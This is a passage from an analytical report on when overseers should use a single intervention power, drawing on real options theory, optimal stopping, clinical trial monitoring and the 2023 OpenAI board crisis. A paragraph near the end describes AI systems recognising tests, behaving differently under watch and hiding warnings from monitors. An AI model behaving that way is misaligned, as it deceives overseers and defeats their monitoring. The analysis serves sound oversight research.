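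With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, b is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Raising volatility to 40 percent lowers b to about 1.37 and raises the threshold to about 3.7 times the cost. A higher payout rate makes waiting more expensive, so doubling it to 8 percent, with volatility at 20 percent, lowers the threshold to about 1.4 times the cost. Pindyck considers volatilities of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects, so a firm that invests whenever benefits exceed costs may be making a large mistake.

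For an overseer, V corresponds to the expected loss averted and I to the loss from using the power. In the running example these are 20 and 10, a ratio of exactly 2. Under the formula, the overseer should act now if volatility is 20 percent, but if it is 40 percent, the overseer should wait until the probability of danger reaches about 37 percent.

Only the direction of these effects can be relied on for safety interventions, because the numbers depend on assumptions that fit factories better than disasters. An overseer should require more than the break-even probability if it can wait and learn, more still if much of the uncertainty will soon clear up, and less if waiting is dangerous.

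The value of a factory has no ceiling, while the expected loss in the example cannot exceed 100, because no probability exceeds 1. The formula also assumes that V moves smoothly, but evidence about a danger often arrives in jumps, as when a document leaks or a test fails. Finally, it assumes that the firm can wait forever, but many safety powers have a known expiry date, and McDonald and Siegel point out that an option with such a date usually has no exact solution of this kind.

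The losses from waiting also differ. A firm that waits gives up a steady income, whereas an overseer may lose nothing for years and then everything in a day. McDonald and Siegel partly cover this case by letting the project's value drop suddenly to zero, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With the 4 percent rates and 20 percent volatility, a 10 percent yearly chance of such a drop lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.5. But they treat the drop as independent of the project's value. A disaster is more likely to strike soon if the danger is real, so evidence of danger makes acting more valuable and waiting riskier.

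Finally, the formula needs a traded asset whose price moves with V. Pindyck notes that without one, the firm can still use the method but has to choose a discount rate, and no theory gives the correct one. No market price tracks the value of averting an AI catastrophe. An overseer would learn more from a rough estimate of h than from a precise-looking value of b.

### When the harm is irreversible too

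In real options theory, the irreversible cost of acting is a reason to wait, but the harm may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighs the two. A rule that makes power stations install filters imposes costs that nobody can recover, while greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years and damage to ecosystems can be permanent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can favour acting too early or too late.

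In the running example, if the overseer can undo a false alarm and recover half the loss it caused, acting now is worth 14 instead of 10. If the overseer can still avert half the loss after the danger strikes, waiting is worth 18 − 10h instead of 18(1 − h).

| Is the cost of a false alarm recoverable? | Is the harm repairable? | Waiting wins if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 44% |
| No | Half | 80% |
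| Half | No | 22% |
| Half | Half | 40% |

The case for waiting is strongest when nobody can undo the action, as with publishing a secret, but others can repair the harm it is meant to prevent. The opposite situation, where the overseer can reverse the action but nobody can reverse the harm, most favors acting early. Halting an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers comes close to this.

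In Pindyck's model, the effects of uncertainty and of a longer-lasting pollutant can cancel out. A government decides when to stop emissions of a pollutant whose cost to society changes at random. Uncertainty multiplies the cost at which the government should act by a factor of the same form as b/(b − 1). With a discount rate of 4 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and no trend in the cost, this doubles the threshold. But a pollutant that never disperses has half the threshold of one that disperses by 4 percent a year, because each tonne does more damage over time.

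Expecting better science can also be a reason either to act now or to wait. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) tests this principle with a model of a product that may prove toxic. People choose how much to consume in each of two periods, and the damage depends on the total. The model compares two societies with the same beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects to learn more before the second period.

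A society that expects to learn has a reason to consume more now. It will make better decisions later and so expects to be better off, which makes sacrifice today less urgent. But its future exposure will also depend on what it learns, so its future is less certain, and cautious people prepare for an uncertain future by consuming less now. For several important classes of preferences and risks, the second effect is stronger only if prudence, which measures how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain, is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common model of preferences, this requires relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly people dislike risk, to be below 1.

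In a numerical example from Gollier and colleagues with risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when people also could not remove the substance after using it. With risk aversion of 2, better information increased early consumption when the substance could be removed, and had no consistent effect when it could not. They note that estimates of risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for caution in their model, but not a decisive one, and the prospect of more research may be a reason to delay precautions.

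For the largest harms, the size of the loss matters more than these refinements. If the loss in the running example were 10,000 and the cost still 10, waiting would be better only if h were below 0.4 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat an AI takeover as irreversible and calculate what a planner acting for humanity would pay to make human extinction less likely. They find that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety, and that a planner who cannot remove the risk may prefer not to develop the technology. That preference reverses only if they assume no upper limit on how much good further wealth can do. Their calculation is of little help with timing, though, because an overseer who can intervene only once may face more than one danger of this size.

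### Learning by going ahead

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is often untrue of a new technology. People discover some of its dangers only by building and using it, so an overseer who halts it may also cut off evidence about those dangers.

Suppose the overseer in the running example can order a short halt that prevents any disaster while it lasts and leaves the main power intact, but lowers the payoff by 3. If the overseer learns the truth during the halt, the halt is worth 18 − 3 = 15. This is better than acting now, and better than waiting without a halt if h is above about 17 percent. If people can learn only from the system in operation, the overseer knows no more at the end of the halt than at the start, and the halt is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

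*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale it up, and it can never scale it back down. The firm learns by doing, as the technology grows, and by waiting, as time passes. A regulator learns in the same two ways but may know less than the firm. The firm is also more eager to scale up than society is, because it bears only part of the harm or takes a large share of the gains. "Waiting" here means holding the technology back, so in this report's terms it is closer to using a power than to keeping one in reserve.

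They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period based on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. The firm may go more slowly, and pays no tax or penalty below the cap.

The paper's first theorem shows that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns and however eager it is within the model's limits. If the firm knows nothing extra, no policy can do better than the regulator making the decisions itself. If the firm does know more, it may stay below the cap. An eager firm holds back only when its reasons would persuade society too, so its restraint does society no harm.

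The second theorem shows that if the technology has only finitely many possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon partway through. Other policies may offer the same guarantee at the start, but at some point the regulator could improve on them, and a firm that foresees this may change its behaviour.

Both theorems concern the worst case, so a regulator that knew how firms learn might do better on average with another policy. They also assume that the regulator can set a new cap in every period without weakening its authority. The holder of a one-shot power cannot do this, and the theorems do not show when it should act.

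Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider that going slowly gives people time to make the technology safer. They assume that a harmful technology may become beneficial, for instance through safety research or new laws, but that this is less likely the further the technology has spread. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy under this assumption, but slowing down can now be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, as long as people use the time.

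With hindsight, they judge that the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was "premature". Their reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by the time they wrote, and that scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

The absence of harm is weak support for this judgement. If the technology were dangerous and had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be about an 86 percent chance of three years without one. Someone who initially thought the technology was 20 percent likely to be dangerous should, after those three years, still think it nearly 18 percent likely. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn about this pattern in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). If a technology's harms are rare and extreme, each year without a disaster makes a firm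 slightly more optimistic. That can be enough to keep the firm going when a regulator with the same belief would stop, so they recommend a hard limit.

Their point about learning is stronger. A pause in 2023 would have delayed whatever researchers could discover only from larger models. But to show that the letter was premature, we would also need to know what researchers could have learned in those six months from the models that already existed, and nobody ran that experiment.

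### When a choice is not an option

Not every postponed decision has option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, cites three conditions for it that the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal set out in 2004. The decision-maker must have a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a real decision to make when the time comes.

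The right to act is often less secure than it looks. At Nevado del Ruiz, no official had sole power to order an evacuation, so those who waited for better evidence could not be sure of being able to order one later. If the power to act is temporary, it may also expire before its holder decides.

The comparison with finance is weakest on how much can be lost. The buyer of a share option can lose no more than its price, but an overseer who waits can lose everything the power was meant to protect. The formula 18(1 − h) accounts for this only if the overseer has an honest estimate of h, and an overseer who thinks of waiting as the cautious choice may never make that estimate.

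The last condition is that the overseer will act if the danger proves real. The calculation assumes this, but by then the overseer may face pressure from investors or have new members who disagree. If it would act with probability q, waiting is worth 18q(1 − h). At h = 0.1, this is more than 10 only if q is above about 62 percent. An overseer that thinks it is less likely than this to act later should act today, even if better evidence is on the way.

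## Deciding from a stream of uncertain warnings

Warnings usually arrive a few at a time, and after each one the overseer has to choose again between acting and waiting. A rule for when to stop waiting and act is called a stopping rule, and finding the one with the best average result is an optimal stopping problem. The rule can use only what has happened so far, so it can't be "act a week before the attack", which would require knowing in advance when the attack will come.

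Suppose a player may roll a die up to three times and wins the number showing when she stops. She can find the best strategy by working backwards. The third roll is worth 3.5 on average, so after the second roll she should keep a 4, 5 or 6. With two rolls left she can therefore expect to win 4.25 on average, so after the first roll she should keep only a 5 or 6. At each point she compares what she gets by stopping with what she can expect if she continues and chooses well later.

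### Quickest detection

The version closest to an overseer's problem began in factories. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raised an alarm when a measurement fell outside set limits. The charts used only the latest measurement, so they were slow to detect small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements too. In 1963, Albert Shiryaev published the best rule for one exact form of the problem.

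In Shiryaev's form, a process starts out safe. Each week it has the same small chance, ρ, of turning dangerous, after which it stays dangerous. The overseer can't see the change, only signals that are more common when the process is dangerous. The overseer acts once, and tries to minimise

P(false alarm) + c × E(delay)

A false alarm here means acting before the process has become dangerous. This is narrower than the earlier meaning, which also included suspending a flawed AI model that nobody would have attacked. The delay is the number of weeks between the process becoming dangerous and the action. The constant c is the loss from one week of undetected danger divided by the loss from a false alarm.

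For the regulator with a single suspension, a real flaw creates a 2 percent chance each month of a $2 billion attack, an expected loss of $40 million a month. If a needless suspension costs $60 million, including the holding value, c is 40/60, or about 0.67 a month (0.15 a week). Unlike the break-even formula, this one doesn't include the cost of a justified use, so it suits powers that are costly mainly when used needlessly.

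Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to act as soon as the probability that the process has turned dangerous reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold stays the same over time because the future risks and the kind of evidence to expect depend only on the current probability. An overseer who reaches 30 percent in week 5 is in the same position as one who reaches it in week 500. This would not be true if the power to intervene were about to expire.

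### A worked example

Suppose warnings come in 5 percent of safe weeks and 30 percent of dangerous ones, and the overseer starts with a 2 percent probability of danger. A warning is six times as likely in a dangerous week as in a safe one, so each warning multiplies the odds of danger by 6. The odds start at 2 to 98. One warning raises them to 12 to 98, a probability of about 11 percent. A second warning in a row raises the probability to 42 percent and a third to 82 percent.

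A quiet week is also evidence. Of dangerous weeks, 70 percent are quiet, compared with 95 percent of safe ones, so each quiet week multiplies the odds of danger by 70/95, or 0.74. One quiet week lowers the probability of danger from 2 to 1.5 percent, or from 42 to 35 percent after two warnings. About six quiet weeks cancel one warning.

These figures assume that the process is either safe or dangerous from the start. In Shiryaev's problem, a safe process can also become dangerous in any week, so the overseer must add the chance of that change before taking account of each week's signal. If that chance is 0.7 percent a week, the probability of danger settles at about 2 percent over a long run of quiet weeks instead of falling toward zero.

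| Warnings in a row | Danger present from the start or never | Danger may begin in any week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| One | 11% | 14% |
| Two | 42% | 51% |
| Three | 82% | 86% |

The number of warnings the overseer should wait for depends on c. Solving the problem backwards for these numbers, starting after a long quiet period, gives the following rules.

| Cost of a week's delay, as a share of a false alarm (c) | When to act |
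|---|---|
| 0.4 | At once, without any warning |
| 0.2 | At the first warning |
| 0.1 | At the second warning in a row |
| 0.05 | At the third warning in a row |

The regulator's c of 0.15 is just high enough to justify acting on the first warning, if we ignore the nine-month window. If the holding value were $60 million instead of $20 million, a false alarm would cost $100 million, c would fall to about 0.09, and the regulator should wait for a second warning.

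Acting only after two warnings in a row is a simpler rule that reduces false alarms but delays action. In a process that stays safe, it would produce a false alarm about once every 420 weeks, compared with once every 20 weeks for acting on a single warning. But once the process was dangerous, two warnings in a row would take about 14 weeks to appear on average, and three in a row about a year. The simpler rule also ignores useful evidence. A warning, a quiet week and another warning raise the probability of danger to 45 percent, nearly as high as two warnings in a row, but an overseer who counts only unbroken runs would restart the count after the quiet week.

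Page's method avoids this. In a rough version for these numbers, the overseer adds six points for a warning, subtracts one for a quiet week, never lets the total fall below zero, and acts when it reaches a set level. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the method needs no estimate of when danger is likely to begin. For a given average time between false alarms, it gives the shortest worst-case delay.

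### How the threshold moves

*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) proves that a larger delay penalty never raises the threshold. The paper also calculates thresholds for a process that becomes dangerous at a rate of 5 percent per unit of time and produces a continuous noisy signal. The last column below shows the threshold that would apply if the overseer learned nothing by waiting.

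| c | Act when the probability of danger reaches | Threshold if waiting taught nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last column comes from comparing the expected loss from waiting with the reduction in the chance of a false alarm. If the probability of danger is p, waiting adds an expected loss of cp per unit of time. It also lowers the chance of a false alarm at rate λ(1 − p), where λ is the rate at which the process turns dangerous, because the danger may begin during the wait. The two are equal at p = λ/(c + λ). Below that level, the overseer should wait even if no evidence is coming.

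The columns differ because waiting has option value. The prospect of better evidence nearly doubles the threshold at c = 0.5, but makes almost no difference at c = 5, when delay is very harmful. A larger loss from false alarms raises the threshold. Doubling that loss halves c, and a fall in c from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 7.1 to 17.4 percent.

Each extra week of delay may also do more harm than the last, as when a dangerous system spreads. If the weekly harm grows exponentially, Liang's theorem implies that the overseer should act earlier than if it were constant. The overseer then needs to consider how long ago the danger probably began, as well as the probability of danger.

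Some overseers would rather cap the chance of a false alarm than estimate the harm from delay. If the cap is α, they can stay within it by waiting to act until the probability of danger reaches 1 − α. A board that tolerates a 10 percent chance of a false alarm would wait for 90 percent, and in the worked example it would still be waiting after three warnings in a row. That may be reasonable for a bolt factory, but the break-even probabilities for evacuations were often below 10 percent. An overseer who demands 90 percent certainty when facing a disaster has in effect decided that delay does very little harm.

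Better signals reduce the conflict between false alarms and delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an approximation for small α:

average delay ≈ ln(1/α) / (D + ln(1/(1 − ρ)))

D measures how much an average signal reveals once the process is dangerous. In the worked example it is 0.30 × ln 6 + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95), or 0.32, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about seven weeks of delay. If warnings came in only 10 percent of dangerous weeks instead of 30 percent, each cut would add about 83 weeks. An overseer with signals that weak would gain more from finding better signals than from adjusting the threshold.

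### Repeated looks and false alarms

Many overseers run a test at intervals rather than calculate a probability of danger. They treat a result as alarming if it would occur less than 5 percent of the time in a safe process. This is reasonable for a single test, but each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the warnings in the worked example are independent, an overseer has a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one false alarm in 52 safe weeks.

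Clinical trials have the same problem, because doctors check the results while patients are still being treated. According to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, a worthless treatment has a 14.2 percent chance of passing a 5 percent test at least once in five equally spaced looks. The chance rises to 19.3 percent with ten looks, and with unlimited looks a pass is certain. Five separate experiments would give a 22.6 percent chance, which is higher than for five looks at a single trial because each of those looks includes the data from earlier ones.

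Statisticians worked on this problem from the 1940s. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that lets an observer stop collecting data as soon as the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining the problem to doctors in two short tables, which showed how repeated looks at the data increase false positives and how strict the threshold at each look must be to prevent this. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07 percent at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent.

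Trials now use stopping boundaries, which specify how strong the evidence must be at each look. The table compares three well-known ones for a trial with five looks and an overall 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. Each figure is the largest p-value that would justify stopping at that look.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.00025% | 0.1% |
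| 2 | 0.79% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 0.42% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.79% | 1.13% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.79% | 2.07% | 2.1% |

Pocock's boundary is equally strict at every look, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a conclusion at the end, and Pocock himself advises against using it. In one example in the slides, a trial that needs 165 patients per group without early looks needs 168 with an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary and 195 with a Pocock-type boundary.

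An overseer who acts on a probability, as in Shiryaev's rule, does not need this correction. If the overseer acts only when the probability of danger is at least 80 percent, at most 20 percent of uses will be false alarms, however often they look, provided the initial probability and the warning rates are right. Stopping boundaries don't need an initial probability, so they suit an overseer who has no agreed estimate of the danger. But they control only the false alarm rate and don't account for the harm a miss would cause.

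The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how an overseer can fail to act on a clear signal. It tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that some thought it unethical to withhold them. In September 1988 the trial's safety board reviewed results in which the groups were labelled only X and Y. Three of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. If group Y was taking the drugs, this difference crossed the boundary for harm in the plan the board had just approved. The board decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking them.

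By April 1989 the count was 13 in group X and 35 in group Y. The board asked which group was taking the drugs and learned that it was Y. It checked whether someone had mislabelled the pills or whether the groups had differed from the start, found neither, and stopped two of the three drugs. The third continued in a second trial until 1991, when it too appeared to be killing patients.

In the seven months between the two meetings, group Y had another 16 deaths or arrests and group X had another 10. The board's delay coincided with about six extra cases, though the numbers are too small to show how many the drugs caused. The board had some reason for caution in 1988, because it had only about 5 percent of the evidence it expected to collect. It had much less reason to decide that the labels made no difference, because the same figures would have been evidence of a large benefit if Y had been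 the placebo group. According to the slides, hiding the labels made members rely more on their preconceptions.

For the second trial, the board accepted a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding harm but only a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. This follows the same logic as a higher c, because a delay in noticing harm does more damage than a delay in noticing a benefit.

Stopping early also distorts the evidence. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, warns that trials tend to stop when results are extreme, so they often exaggerate the effect. An overseer who acts when warnings peak should likewise expect the danger to look smaller afterwards, even if the decision was right.

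### Choosing the best single occasion

The best-known stopping problem is the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the single best one. The best strategy is to reject the first 37 percent of candidates and then hire the first one who is better than all the earlier ones. With many candidates, this finds the best one about 37 percent of the time.

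The rule rarely suits an overseer. It uses only rankings, so it ignores how large the danger is, and it assumes that waiting does no harm. A regulator who applied it to 39 weekly reports would not act on the first 14, however alarming they were. The regulator would then suspend the model in the first week that looked worse than all earlier ones, even if every week had been mild. If the worst week fell among the first 14, the regulator would reach the end of the period without finding a worse one.

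Looking for the single best occasion makes more sense when using a power always does some good, but more at some times than at others. For example, an insider who can brief legislators only once might have to choose between several hearings. Even then, the 37 percent rule is best only if the insider can only rank the hearings and gains nothing from picking the second best. If the insider can estimate what each hearing is worth, working backwards is better, as in the die game.

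*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) studies this kind of problem in chess, where an adviser may replace one of a player's moves in each game. The gain from intervening is the player's expected result after the advised move minus their expected result after their own move. Both depend on how well that player will play afterwards. An adviser who could see the whole game in advance would intervene where the gain is largest, but during a live game the adviser must decide at each move whether to intervene or wait for a larger gain, which is an optimal stopping problem.

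A model was trained on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different strengths move and how often they win. Simulations at 100,000 random positions for each of five skill levels compared the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best with the move most likely to help a player of that level win. With the second kind of move, the weakest players won over 2 percent more often and the strongest about 0.3 percent more often.

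Twenty players recruited from local chess clubs then played 600 games in total. Each player had ten games that started after their own kind of move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after the move suited to their level. For players rated below 2000, advice suited to their level did significantly better than both alternatives, by more than 35 percent at the lowest level. The strongest players did equally well with either kind of advice.

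The experiment tested which move to advise, not when to advise it. Narayanan and colleagues chose the 100 starting positions because their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percent there, so the large differences do not apply to ordinary positions. The players also could not reject the advice. Still, the results suggest that the value of a single intervention depends on who has to carry on afterwards. A board that dismisses a chief executive should consider how the actual successor and staff are likely to perform, because it may not be able to correct them later.

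### Where the assumptions fail

Shiryaev's rule requires the overseer to know how often warnings occur in safe and in dangerous conditions. A factory can learn this from past faults, but a new danger may have no past dangerous weeks to count. Errors in these rates compound with each warning. Suppose the overseer assumes that warnings come in 5 percent of safe weeks, but the true rate is 10 percent. After three warnings in a row, the overseer would put the probability of danger at 82 percent when it should be about 36 percent. Before acting on a run of warnings, an overseer should check how often the same warnings appear in systems known to be safe.

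The rule also assumes that the process will eventually turn dangerous. Ford, James and Molloy (2019), in *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, show that this assumption can outweigh signals that are too weak. They simulated 1,000 series of 5,000 measurements each, in which nothing changed. When the signals were strong enough, the calculated probability of a change was reasonable, but below a critical strength the method calculated a high probability that a change had happened.

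By their formula, this could happen to an overseer who thinks the process has a 2 percent chance of turning dangerous each week and who gets warnings in 5 percent of safe weeks and 10 percent of dangerous ones. The overseer might then use the power mainly because time had passed. One remedy is to allow for a chance that the process never becomes dangerous. Ford and colleagues suggest methods that need no assumption about when the process will become dangerous.

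The calculation also treats each warning as independent of the others once we know whether the process is safe. But warnings often share a cause, as when two laboratories use the same faulty test or three newspapers rely on one source. Suppose that after one warning, a second is 50 percent likely if the process is safe, because the same fault persists, and 60 percent likely if it is dangerous. The second warning then raises the probability of danger from 11 percent to only 13 percent, instead of the 42 percent it would reach if the warnings were independent. If three reports all repeat one original observation, the probability should stay at 11 percent rather than rise to 82 percent.

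Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that an exactly optimal rule is hard to find when signals are not independent. Under fairly general conditions, a fixed probability threshold is still nearly optimal if the overseer allows very few false alarms and the probability accounts for the dependence. This result gives little assurance to an overseer whose threshold is 10 or 20 percent, since most of its interventions will be false alarms.

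The theory assumes that the process being monitored does not react to being watched, which is its most serious problem for oversight of companies or AI systems. Counting a volcano's earthquakes does not change how many occur, but a company that knows which warnings could lead to a suspension has a reason to produce fewer of them, either by making its product safer or by hiding the problem. An AI system that can recognise tests may also behave differently during them.

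If concealment halves the warning rate in dangerous weeks from 30 to 15 percent, three warnings in a row again justify only about a 36 percent probability of danger, and quiet weeks become much weaker evidence of safety. If it lowers the rate to 5 percent, warnings provide no information. An overseer who still relied on the old rates would become more confident with each quiet week that a dangerous system was safe. This error is worst if the most dangerous systems are also the best at hiding problems.

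Even honest people change their behaviour when they know a trial's interim results. The FDA's guideline warns that the effects on the trial are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for", and recommends showing interim results to an independent committee but not to the company, doctors or patients. An overseer can likewise keep some tests confidential and give more weight to signals the watched party cannot control, such as reports from outside users or unannounced inspections. It should also estimate how likely a week without warnings would be if someone were trying to prevent them.

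## Powers that weaken while their holder waits

The earlier comparison of acting now with waiting allowed for the danger striking first, but assumed that the overseer would still have the power afterwards. A perishable power may be gone by then. Let d be the chance of losing it during the wait. In the running example, acting now is worth 10. If a real danger has a 20 percent chance of striking during the wait (h = 0.2), waiting is worth

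0.2 × (1 − 0.2) × 90 × (1 − d) = 14.4(1 − d)

Acting now is better than waiting once d exceeds about 31 percent. If an overseer has a 3 percent chance of losing its power each month, d would reach that level in about a year.

The relevant value of d is the one that applies if the danger is real, because otherwise the overseer has no use for the power. This makes a large difference when the danger comes from someone who can attack the overseer's position. Suppose a board thinks its chief executive is 20 percent likely to be dangerously dishonest. A dishonest executive would have a 60 percent chance of replacing the board's majority during the wait, while under an honest one the majority would have a 10 percent chance of changing through ordinary turnover. With d at 60 percent, waiting is worth only 5.8, so the board should act now. Using the average d of 20 percent would make waiting seem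 better.

### The right to act and the support behind it

A board with enough votes can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal won't last unless staff, investors and a successor accept it. Waiting can weaken that support even as it makes the vote easier to win. For example, the chief executive's allies may leave the board and give the critics a majority, while the company's success makes the chief executive harder to replace.

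Suppose a dismissal lasts with probability s, and a board whose dismissal fails still loses 10 but averts nothing. Acting now is worth 20s − 10, which is positive only if s is above 0.5. At s = 0.6, it is worth 2. If a few weeks of preparation would raise s to 0.9, acting would be worth 8, ignoring the small chance that the danger strikes in those weeks. Preparation often means telling more people, so the chief executive may hear of the plan and block it. The board should still prepare unless the chance of being blocked is above 75 percent.

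### OpenAI, November 2023

The dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board is unusually well documented because a lawsuit made the participants testify under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit purpose. His lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He rejected the word "planning" because, he said, removal had not been feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

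Fortune (2023) reported that three directors, Will Hurd, Shivon Zilis and Reid Hoffman, had stepped down earlier that year. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four who eventually voted against Altman were a majority of the six, but would have been one short of a majority on the earlier board of nine.

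They could easily have lost it. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* includes extracts from Toner's deposition, in which she said that Altman had proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner thought the conflict fell well short of the standard the directors had agreed on. The board could not agree on new members, partly because Altman tended to prefer people with a commercial background to experts in AI safety. In October Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave. If she had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three.

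By then Sutskever was talking to the independent directors about Altman. They asked him for screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

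On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day they said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

The directors had not warned staff or investors, and they were slow to explain themselves afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain their reasons or resign, or else the executive team would quit. Sutskever recalled another meeting, where executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent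 with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire Altman and every OpenAI employee. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, and that he changed sides because he thought the company would be destroyed.

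On 21 November, four days after the announcement, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, but D'Angelo kept his (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024).

### What the witnesses said at the trial

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that the board had no single reason for dismissing Altman, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In her earlier deposition, she had confirmed six incidents that contributed to the dismissal. In one, OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand. Three others concerned whether new versions of GPT-4 had been through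 the company's internal safety review.

Murati's testimony supported parts of both sides' accounts. She said that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board (Futurism, *Under Oath*). But she described her concerns as entirely about management. She had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner complained that Murati would not tell her own team how much her information had influenced the decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see who would prevail and did not realize that her own stance would determine it.

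*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he did not accept that the directors had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by a stable one that would work with him. By his account, summarised in Quartz (2026), the directors offered little justification beyond saying that he had not been forthcoming with them.

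OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. His claims also did not cover whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

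### Too late, too early or badly prepared

Altman's position became much stronger during the year or more that Sutskever considered removing him. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Employees' shares became extremely valuable. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that compensating staff for their shares if they moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Some of the evidence against Altman was also old by then, since Murati had given him a written list of complaints in September 2022. Poor information probably slowed the directors down. Toner complained that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

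But the board could not have acted much earlier. Altman's critics did not have a majority in 2022, so an attempt then would probably have failed and alerted him. The avoidable delay was at most the few months between the last of the three resignations and November 2023. Nothing in the testimony suggests that staff would have accepted the dismissal more readily at the start of those months, when ChatGPT was already a great success.

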